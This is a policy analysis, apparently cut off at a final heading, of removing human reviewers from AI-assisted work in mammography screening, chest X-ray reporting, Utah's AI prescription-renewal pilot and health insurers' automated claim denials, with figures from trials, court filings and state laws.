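*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation in screening mammography* notes that more than 99 per cent of screening mammograms show no cancer. The largest savings would therefore come from having no one read the least suspicious scans. MASAI and PRAIM both report what radiologists found in such scans. The MASAI figures come from the safety check and cover scores 1 to 7.

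| Scans the software rated least suspicious | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 30,464 | 262,055 |
| Share of all scans | 76% | 57% |
| Cancers found by radiologists | 6 | 45 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 253 | 3,022 |

In MASAI, radiologists read about 5,000 of these scans for each cancer they found, which would take 100 hours at 50 scans an hour. For each cancer found, they also recalled 42 women who did not have cancer. A health service with too few radiologists could reasonably decide that they would save more lives by spending those 100 hours on other work.

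Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans labelled normal, detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than with ordinary double reading, and recalls 15 per cent lower. The extra cancers come largely from the safety net, which a hospital can use while people continue to read every scan, so that is the right comparison for this decision rather than ordinary double reading. Compared with that, leaving the normal scans unread would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among them in the software group.

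These figures also understate the misses, because they count only cancers that a radiologist noticed. In PRAIM, radiologists in the software group found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 scans labelled normal, while those in the control group, who did not use the software to report their findings, found 2.3. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds reading a scan labelled normal, against 30 seconds for one without a label. The difference in detection is barely larger than chance would produce, and radiologists chose which scans to read with the software. Still, the difference is consistent with the label making them look less carefully, which would have already reduced the last reader's value.

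OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer Screening* describes a trial in Córdoba, Spain, in which Elías-Cabot and colleagues had software mark low-risk scans as normal without a radiologist reading them, while two radiologists read the others with its help. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that the researchers applied two reading strategies to scans from more than 30,000 women. According to the abstract reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer, the software strategy cut radiologists' work by 63.6 per cent and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised recalls by 14.8 per cent and failed the non-inferiority test on that measure. The gain in detection is a net figure, so the software may still have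 missed cancers in the scans that no radiologist read.

Radiologists disagree about going beyond replacing the second reader. Fredrik Strand told AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, that AI can now replace radiologists' readings. He was senior author on a 2023 Swedish study in which software alone did as well as double reading. Gommers, quoted by ecancer, says MASAI does not support replacing radiologists, because at least one read every scan.

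Removing the last reader also removes someone who can act on facts outside the image. In the safety analysis, radiologists recalled 440 women with scores of 1 to 9, of whom 114 had reported a symptom, such as a lump. A screening unit that lets software clear scans needs another way to send women who report symptoms for tests.

Ordinary audit samples are of little use for errors this rare. To show that the software misses fewer than one visible cancer in 5,000 scans, radiologists would have to read about 15,000 randomly chosen scans and find none. A better method is to review a woman's earlier mammogram whenever she develops an interval cancer, and record whether the software had cleared it. This requires few readings, but the results can take up to two years.

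### Chest X-rays and the rules on unread scans

Chest X-rays are harder to clear automatically than mammograms because disease is more common. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the share with an abnormality at 1 to 20 per cent. Danish researchers used X-rays from 1,961 patients at four hospitals to estimate how many normal ones software could clear without adding to diagnostic errors, according to the Radiological Society of North America. A study of that size cannot rule out rare misses. If software cleared 500 X-rays without a mistake, the true miss rate among cleared scans could still be 0.6 per cent, about 30 times the rate at which radiologists found cancers in MASAI's low-scoring mammograms.

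A much larger British study compared a program called ChestLink with clinicians' reports on 82,761 chest X-rays, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. But agreement with a report is weaker evidence than a diagnosis, because a disease that both the clinician and the software miss counts as agreement.

ChestLink is already allowed to report normal X-rays in Europe without a radiologist. Its maker, the Lithuanian company Oxipit, obtained the CE mark that a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. Fischer (2022), in *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink*, reports that the approval covers 32 European countries and that the company expects the program to handle 15 to 40 per cent of a department's daily reporting. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has since 2018 allowed software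 to screen the eye scans of people with diabetes without a specialist.

For mammograms, each screening programme's rules matter as much as the device's approval. Britain's programme has two people read every mammogram. Germany's required two independent readings throughout PRAIM under a binding national guideline, so a German clinic could not have left a scan unread however well the software performed. Eisemann and colleagues want new guidelines to define when software can replace double reading, after an assessment of the risks and of who would be legally responsible for a missed cancer.

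## Prescription renewals in Utah: removing physicians in stages

Utah plans to remove physicians from prescription renewals in stages, without first running a randomised trial like the one in Sweden. When a long-term prescription runs out in the United States, a licensed prescriber normally has to renew it before the pharmacy can supply more. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which an AI system made by the company Doctronic makes that decision. Physicians approve every renewal at first. In later stages they would review renewals only after the pharmacy had received them, and eventually only a sample.

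### What the system can renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms. Although it is titled a draft, both sides signed it in October 2025. The attached list has 192 drugs in nine classes, though press reports often give 190 or 191. It ranges from vitamin E and melatonin to antidepressants, birth control and apixaban, which prevents blood clots. The system can extend an existing prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a treatment or change a dose. The agreement excludes controlled substances and injectables.

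A renewal goes through four steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician.
3. The system asks what the medicine is for, whether it works, and whether the patient has had side effects, new symptoms, new allergies or changes in health. It also asks about laboratory tests and checks the patient's other medicines for interactions.
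4. It either recommends the renewal or escalates the case to a physician.

The AI system should escalate when the information conflicts, when the case is too complex, or when the medicine may be causing complications. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system.

### Three stages, counted in patients

| Stage | Patients | Renewals that physicians check | Timing |
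|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | All | Before the pharmacy receives them |
| Two | Next 1,000 | All | Afterwards |
| Three | Everyone else | 5–10% each month | Afterwards |

Physicians thus review renewals before they are issued in stage one, review them afterward in stage two, and audit only a sample in stage three. A quick check in stage two would still limit the harm from a medicine that does damage over months, but not from one that causes a severe bleed in the first week.

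Early press reports described a stricter rule. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class, and Medical Economics (2026) gave the same figure. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, added that physicians would then review a random sample of about 10 per cent. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* later placed a 10 per cent sample in the second stage.

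The signed contract governs because it supersedes any other understanding between the parties, who can change it only in writing. Its figure of 250 patients is a total across all drugs. It requires physicians to check every renewal in stage two, and gives 10 per cent only as the upper end of the range for stage three. The state described the same sequence in April 2026, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

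The contract lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often the system approves a request and how often physicians agree with it, but sets no numerical threshold for moving to the next stage. The state's letter requires "consistent safety" before stage two, which leaves the decision to officials' judgement. They can refuse, since the state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. But without a threshold fixed in advance, they could also treat almost any result as a pass.

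### What 250 patients can prove

If physicians reviewed one renewal for each of 250 patients and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, by the calculation used earlier for benefit claims. Stage one therefore could not show that the system met a pass mark of 1 per cent.

That limit applies to all the drugs together. If the 250 patients were spread evenly over the 192 drugs, there would be about 1.3 per drug. Only five of the drugs are in the class that prevents blood clots, so about seven patients would be taking one of them. Even if all seven renewals were free of errors, the error rate for that class could be as high as 35 per cent. By the end of stage two there would be about 33 such patients, and with no errors among them the rate could still be as high as 9 per cent. In practice some drugs are far more common than others, so the evidence is better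 for those and worse for the rest.

The rule in the press reports would have given much stronger evidence. With 250 error-free cases in each of the nine classes, the state could put each class's error rate below about 1.2 per cent. But these classes are crude segments. The cardiovascular class includes both atorvastatin, a widely used cholesterol drug, and flecainide, which controls heart rhythm and can be dangerous for some patients. A sample of 250 cardiovascular renewals might not include any for flecainide. It would be better to group drugs by how much harm a wrong renewal could do and how quickly.

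Counting by class would also be slow. At a rate of 250 patients in ten months, a pilot would need more than seven years to reach the 2,250 required for nine classes. The state could avoid most of that delay by ending physician review of common, low-risk drugs as soon as there was enough evidence for them, and keeping it for everything else.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent. Physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommendations and 69 per cent of the escalations. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information before renewing. At least one physician accepted the renewal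 in 97 per cent of all recommended cases.

For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out as follows:

| System's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second would have renewed | 43 |
| Renew | Both wanted more information | 22 |
| Escalate | Physician agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

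If nobody had reviewed the recommendations, 65 in every 1,000 patients would have received a medicine that a physician wanted to hold back, usually until there was a laboratory result or other confirmation. These prescriptions would not necessarily have been dangerous. By about the third month, Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents.

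The 87 overly cautious escalations led to unnecessary telehealth appointments and delays. The state's data sheet, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), describes overcaution as welcome in a new system. But Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests.

Tuning would change the system that physicians have been checking. If it turned 100 of the 280 escalations into renewals, and physicians would have held back 20 of those, the share of renewals that a physician wanted to hold back would rise from 9 to about 10.4 per cent. After such a change, the state should restart the count of 250 patients.

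### How many cases there were

The published results give percentages but not the number of cases. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small and reports that the pilot was still in stage one after seven months. That suggests no more than about 250 patients, unless the state continued full review beyond that number. There may have been more renewals than patients, because some patients came back for a second or third prescription.

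If there were 250 requests, the system recommended 180 renewals, fewer than the number of drugs on the list. The 91 per cent would then have a margin of error of about 4 points. Both physicians would have wanted more information in about five cases, and the true rate of such cases could be from 1 to 6 per cent. With fewer requests, the results would be less certain. The published figures are not broken down by drug class.

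### What agreement by either of two physicians shows

The 97 per cent figure shows that physicians often disagree about renewals. In about two-thirds of the cases where the first physician wanted more information, the second would have gone ahead without it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, also reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with one another. It would therefore be unreasonable to require the system to satisfy every physician, just as the injury-coding software could not match every expert when the experts disagreed.

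But the second review could only raise the figure, because the second physician looked only at the renewals that the first had questioned, not at the 655 that the first had approved. If a renewal counted as sound only when both physicians accepted it, the figure would be 91 per cent, or lower if the second objected to any of the 655. Both physicians wanted more information in 22 cases. If the first physicians' doubts had been a matter of chance, the second would have shared them in about six. The higher actual number suggests that some of the doubts were justified, although knowing that the first had objected may have influenced the second physician.

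Neither percentage measures whether the renewals were right. The physicians judged them on the information the system had gathered. If a patient did not mention a new kidney disease, the system and both physicians could approve a medicine that had become unsafe. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and were reviewing a decision the system had already made, so automation bias could have made them more likely to agree with it.

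Doctronic's earlier evidence had the same weakness. In the company's study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases. Urgent care mostly deals with new and short-lived problems, so the pilot's 91 per cent, which comes from actual renewals, is more relevant.

In a better test, independent physicians with each patient's full health record would review randomly chosen renewals. The review would be blind, like the one behind the injury-coding answer key. Someone would also contact each patient after 90 days to ask about side effects and missed doses. Even a hundred cases would help show how often the system and its reviewers miss the same fact.

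### Missing health records and riskier drugs

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) examines the problem of missing information. Surescripts shows which medicines a patient collected, while a health record can also include kidney tests, blood pressure, a new pregnancy or a specialist's decision to stop a drug. The Office nevertheless decided not to require access to the record for renewal, because about 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and a strict requirement could exclude the people who most need the service. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and ask those who decline for a reason.

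The Office's main argument is that ordinary renewals are also often made with little information. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill of most medicines without the prescriber's approval. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the system with an ideal physician, but it would be stronger if someone had measured how often ordinary renewals are wrong. The Office also acknowledges that missing information matters most in long-term treatment, which is what the pilot covers.

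A second argument in the memorandum is weaker. The Office reasons that health records add little safety because the list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memorandum proposes laboratory requirements for several drugs on the list:

| Medicine | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel (prevent clots) | Ask about bleeding each time, require current laboratory results, and have a physician see the patient at about day 90 and then twice a year |
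| Prednisone, long-term (a steroid) | Physician visit at day 60 and then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone (for blood pressure) | Blood test within 30 days of the first renewal, and a physician visit at day 90 |

These rules are a clear improvement because they treat riskier drugs as separate segments. But the contract's stages still count all patients together, so physicians could stop approving clopidogrel renewals because the system had done well with allergy tablets. The state should also evaluate the evidence separately for each segment.

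### The licensing board asks for a suspension

Eleven of the 14 members of the state's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter on 20 April asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It objected that every renewal requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and benefit, and that without one a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians also opposed letting an AI system approve renewals without a physician's review at the time of renewal.

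The state refused the next day, saying that physicians were still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that it could change or cancel the pilot if problems appeared. Patients must also see a clinician after a limited number of renewals, which the contract does not specify.

The reply answers the demand for an immediate suspension better than it answers the clinical objection. Review of every renewal is a good reason to let stage one continue, but the board was concerned about what would happen without that review. A pass mark for each group of drugs would address this concern, and the board is well qualified to help set one. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the pilot was a doctor. The state has since set up a joint working group with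 the board, according to Fierce Healthcare.

### The harm from missed medicine

Doctronic's founders argue that delay is dangerous too. They wrote in a blog post, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*, that "the status quo is the biggest risk." Co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30 per cent of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. The state's memorandum cites a similar death estimate from the medical literature.

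A delayed renewal can harm the same patients as a wrong one. Someone who takes apixaban for an irregular heartbeat may have a stroke if the supply runs out, or a serious bleed if the prescription continues after it has become unsafe. Escalating this patient's request is not automatically safe, because the supply could run out during the wait, so a physician needs to decide quickly.

However, the national figures are a poor guide to how many deaths a renewal service could prevent. Pavelle's 30 per cent includes people who cannot afford their medicine, and faster renewal does not lower the price. The argument also supports the service better than it supports removing physicians. Patients can already use Doctronic at any hour without an appointment while a physician approves each renewal, so removing the physician saves only the time the approval takes. The medical benefit would be tiny if approval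 takes an hour but could be considerable if it takes three days. The state should publish that waiting time alongside the agreement rates.

It will also need evidence that patients miss fewer doses. About three months into the pilot, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had only anecdotal evidence of benefits, such as help in several languages, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for the later stages. On that schedule, officials would have to decide whether to end prior review before they knew how much the service helped patients.

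### Liability and the pressure to expand

Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford University, takes a middle position. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, she argues that the pilot deserves careful analysis because renewal requests add unpaid work to physicians' days and many long-term prescriptions change little. But TechTarget reports that she finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an error injures a patient. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she notes that courts have not yet settled that question.

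The contract preserves an injured patient's right to sue. It also protects physicians from state disciplinary action if their only role in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. In the later stages, a prescription could therefore carry the name of a physician who had never read it. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office asked Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause and to stop applying the cap to renewals. The company has malpractice insurance for the system, and the state's slides list clearer liability terms among the pilot's improvements.

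Mello considers most of the drugs low-risk and worries more about "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an approved system with less scrutiny than the original received. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs, including the GLP-1 medicines used for diabetes and weight loss, once it has shown that the system is safe. Under the current contract, Doctronic could use good results with tablets to support a request to add injections, although those results would be weak evidence about injections.

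### Where the pilot stood in late 2026

In July the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to Perrone. In October physicians still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The state had begun an independent evaluation but had not yet published the results. The 12-month contract was due to end on 24 October unless the state granted the one extension allowed, of up to 12 months. On 4 November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported that Utah had kept the programme and dropped two drugs from the list.

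Physicians have therefore not yet left any part of the process, and the pilot provides no evidence about what happens when they do.

Utah has meanwhile approved similar schemes on somewhat better terms. One lets an app from Nolla Health prescribe eight acne creams and gels. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, reviews those for the next 400 weekly after the fact, and then checks at least 10 per cent a month. The first stage covers about 12 patients per drug, compared with 1.3 for Doctronic. The likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The licensing board chose the physician who oversees the reviews.

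The other scheme, from August AI, is closer to Doctronic's. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a system that renews long-term medicines for stable adults and screens them for suicidal thoughts. According to HealthDay, August AI must get regulators' written approval before it reduces human oversight.

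## Health-insurance claims in the United States: automatic approvals and human denials

Utah's prescription system can recommend a renewal but cannot refuse one, so it has to pass doubtful requests to a physician. A growing number of American states have a similar rule for health insurers. Software may approve treatment, but a clinician must make any decision to refuse payment on medical grounds. This rule protects patients only if the clinician examines the case, and doctors at one large insurer spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial.

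### Who pays for each mistake

American insurers judge whether care is medically necessary at three times. In prior authorisation, a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before giving it. In a continued-stay review, the insurer decides whether to keep paying for someone already in a facility. In claim review, the insurer decides after treatment whether to pay the bill. A physician who checks a proposed denial before the insurer sends it is doing prior review, which is different from prior authorisation and can happen even after the patient has been treated.

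According to the health-policy organisation KFF, insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions in 2024 in Medicare Advantage, through which private insurers provide benefits under the federal Medicare programme.

An insurer that wrongly approves a claim pays for the treatment, while a wrongful denial leaves the patient to pay for it or go without. Wrongful approvals can also hurt members, since an unnecessary operation can injure them and they pay for waste through their premiums. But an insurer sees every bill it pays, so it can look for wrongful approvals and has a financial reason to. It may never learn of a wrongful denial unless somebody appeals.

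### Cigna's list of tests and diagnoses

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used a computer to check some of its cheaper claims against a list of the illnesses for which it accepted each test or treatment. The list was called PxDx, for "procedure-to-diagnosis". If the diagnosis code on a claim didn't match the procedure code, the claim went to one of the company's doctors for denial. Former employees said that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one said that signing 50 took only 10 seconds.

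Internal records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, the same work would have taken 25,000 hours. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in those two months, about 40 hours' work at the average speed.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It declined to explain further. It also pointed out that these reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. That is fair, but patients were still billed for the treatment.

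If the records and the former employees are right, this review was purely nominal. However, the speed of the denials doesn't show how many were wrong. A list can correctly reject a test that makes no sense for the diagnosis. Nobody outside Cigna knows how many claims PxDx approved.

One case shows the kind of mistake that a list can cause. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, though he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his records and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

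Some Cigna customers are suing over the system. On 30 October 2026, they asked a federal court in California to let them represent 3 million members, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*.

### When a proper review costs more than the claim

Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor looked at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying for an inexpensive test cost less than refusing it. PxDx made it affordable to refuse such claims. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led its development, defends it by saying that the list targeted care that was unneeded or even harmful, that checking each refusal by hand would add administrative expense, and that everyone gains when health care costs less.

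In a 2014 presentation, Cigna estimated that adding a test for nerve damage to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. At the time, it was paying every claim for the test without review. Cigna acknowledged a "negative customer experience" in the presentation but went ahead with the change.

If each of those denials had required a $200 review, Cigna would have spent more on reviewing than it saved. Under a law requiring proper review, it would therefore probably have kept paying for all 17,800 nerve tests, including any that were useless, rather than examine each one carefully. For small claims, requiring a proper human review before a denial protects patients even when no review takes place, because approval is cheaper.

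The cost argument is much weaker for expensive care. KFF reports that traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2023. Even if a proper review costs $300, reviewing pays for itself if it prevents one unnecessary stay for every 53 reviews. An insurer can therefore afford to have a physician read the file before it refuses such a stay.

Appeals do little to correct the insurer's incentive to deny claims. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who did not work on PxDx, described that incentive to ProPublica: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If an insurer wrongly refused 1,000 claims of $350 each, and 5 per cent of the patients appealed and won, it would pay 50 claims and keep $332,500.

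### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

The other well-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a statistical tool that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses. It estimates, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or therapy after a hospital stay. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in November 2023, patients and their families allege that the company used the tool in place of physicians to deny care.

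HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, sets out the claims in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The newsletter also reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, staff had little freedom to act on what they knew about a patient.

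UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides anything. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but cannot refuse it. They send doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. As described, this is the division of work that the states now require.

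According to the same document, coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to check whether a stay is still necessary. The prediction could therefore shorten stays even if no physician ever saw it. A patient first checked on day 12 can lose coverage eight days earlier than an identical patient first checked on day 20. UnitedHealth adds that coordinators set the schedule by their own clinical judgement, but how freely they can do so depends on whether the alleged 1 per cent target existed.

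The lawsuit has established little so far. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the contract claims to continue. These depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, so the court will not rule on whether the denials were medically right. The families argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the claims review the company had promised. Under this argument, human review is part of what members pay for, and those who did not get it lost something even if the insurer would have refused their claims anyway.

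In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company evaluated and paid its coordinators. The court did not require UnitedHealth to hand over the source code or data. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) expressly leaves for later whether the tool makes coverage decisions. It also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the contractor and the tool were introduced together, the increase cannot be attributed to the tool.

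Other figures suggest that the contractor matters at least as much as the software. NaviHealth denied 73 per cent of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68 per cent of those for inpatient rehabilitation, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, from Becker's. The court accepted that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either kind of care, so removing the software would not change those denial rates.

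Magistrate Judge Elkins gave the families until 31 December to ask to represent a wider class and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may slip, because on 1 September she let UnitedHealth add a new defence and asked both sides to propose later deadlines (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

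### Why reversed appeals are not an error rate

The 90 per cent error rate that news reports often attribute to nH Predict comes from the families' complaint. The complaint alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would have re-examined the other 99,800, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.2 per cent to almost 100 per cent.

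Better data narrow the range only slightly. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026, covers requests to 19 insurers for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The insurers refused 12 per cent of requests, patients and providers appealed 18 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of the refusals that were appealed. The table below adds the figures that HEALTH CARE un-covered gives for all Medicare Advantage requests in 2023. It counts each reversal as an error and each upheld denial as correct.

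| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% | almost 100% |
| All Medicare Advantage requests, 2023 | 12% | over 80% | about 10% | about 98% |
| Skilled nursing admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |

The people who appeal are not a random sample of those denied. They may have the strongest cases, and if so, uncontested denials would be correct more often than contested ones. But a frail patient with a strong case may be too ill to appeal, or may have gone home. An insurer cannot assume that patients who don't appeal agree with the denial, since Michigan reversed most of its fraud findings that had not been appealed.

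An insurer may reverse a denial because the doctor sent records with the appeal that the first reviewer never had, so a reversal doesn't always prove that the first decision was careless. Insurers also decide the first appeal themselves, so the reversal rate depends partly on how willing they are to change their decisions. The American Hospital Association notes that insurers reversed only 36 per cent of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals. That could mean that the first decisions were better or that insurers were less willing to reverse them.

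The watchdog found a slightly higher reversal rate, 97 per cent, for naviHealth's skilled nursing denials. Critics cite this as evidence against nH Predict, but UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorisation in May 2023, a year before these decisions. If so, the 97 per cent reflects on naviHealth's people and procedures.

A random sample of uncontested denials would show much more than any number of appeals. Suppose independent physicians read the full records for 200 of them and would have approved 60, an error rate of 30 per cent, plus or minus 6 percentage points. At that rate, of every 1,000 skilled nursing denials, about 246 of the 820 that nobody appealed would be wrong. Adding the 171 that insurers reversed would bring the overall error rate to about 42 per cent.

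The first segment to sample is people who already live in nursing homes. Insurers refused 40 per cent of their requests for skilled nursing care, compared with 11 per cent for everyone else. The difference may be justified, since some of these residents may not need more care than they already get. It barely shows in the overall refusal rate of 12 per cent because nursing home residents made only a few per cent of the requests.

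### The rule that states have adopted

California passed the first of the new laws, SB 1120, in September 2024. Since January 2025, software there may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and a licensed physician or other qualified professional must make that decision. A tool that assists with the decision must use the patient's medical history and circumstances, and state agencies can inspect it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Arizona, Connecticut, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas followed in 2025, as Pluribus News reports in *New laws curb AI use in health insurance denials*. Seven more states passed laws in 2026, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026).

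| State law | In force from | Notable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, SB 5395 | June 2026 | Licensed clinicians remain responsible for decisions |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director reviews each denial individually |
| Alabama, SB 63 | October 2026 | Insurers disclose when they use AI in a review |
| Utah, SB 319 | January 2027 | Insurers disclose AI use to the state and on their websites |
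| Georgia, SB 444 | January 2027 | Insurers may use AI to automate tasks |

An early version of the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) stated that insurers could not use artificial intelligence to deny a claim. The enacted version does not mention AI. It requires the medical director to use "independent medical judgment" and not to rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The enacted wording is better because it covers both PxDx, a list of permitted combinations that a company could plausibly say was not artificial intelligence, and a doctor who signs whatever a nurse recommends.

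Signing 50 denials at once can hardly count as individual review under that law. But the statute sets no minimum review time and does not require the director to open the patient's records, so a doctor who clicked through the same denials one at a time, at ten seconds each, would be harder to challenge. Maryland asks insurers to report every quarter whether they used AI or other software in their denials, according to the American Medical Association. Those reports show which tools insurers use, but not whether anyone checked the results.

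### WISeR and reviewers paid from savings

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely requires prior authorisation. In January 2026 it began testing the practice for a limited set of services under a programme called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The test covers six states and includes skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Medicare chose these services partly because they can be wasteful or harm patients, which is the insurers' best argument for any kind of review.

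Technology companies use AI to help carry out the reviews. To protect patients, the terms that Medicare announced in 2025 require a licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse payment, as the state laws do. But the clinician works for a company with a financial interest in denials, because Medicare pays the company a share of the spending that its reviews prevent, adjusted for measures of quality. If the share were 10 per cent, a company would earn $500 by refusing a $5,000 procedure and nothing by approving it.

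Medicare cannot judge whether WISeR works from savings alone, because a wrongful refusal saves as much money as a correct one. It would also need independent clinicians to re-examine a random sample of refusals, including uncontested ones, and it should deduct from a company's fee whatever the company earned on wrongful refusals.

### Making the human denial count

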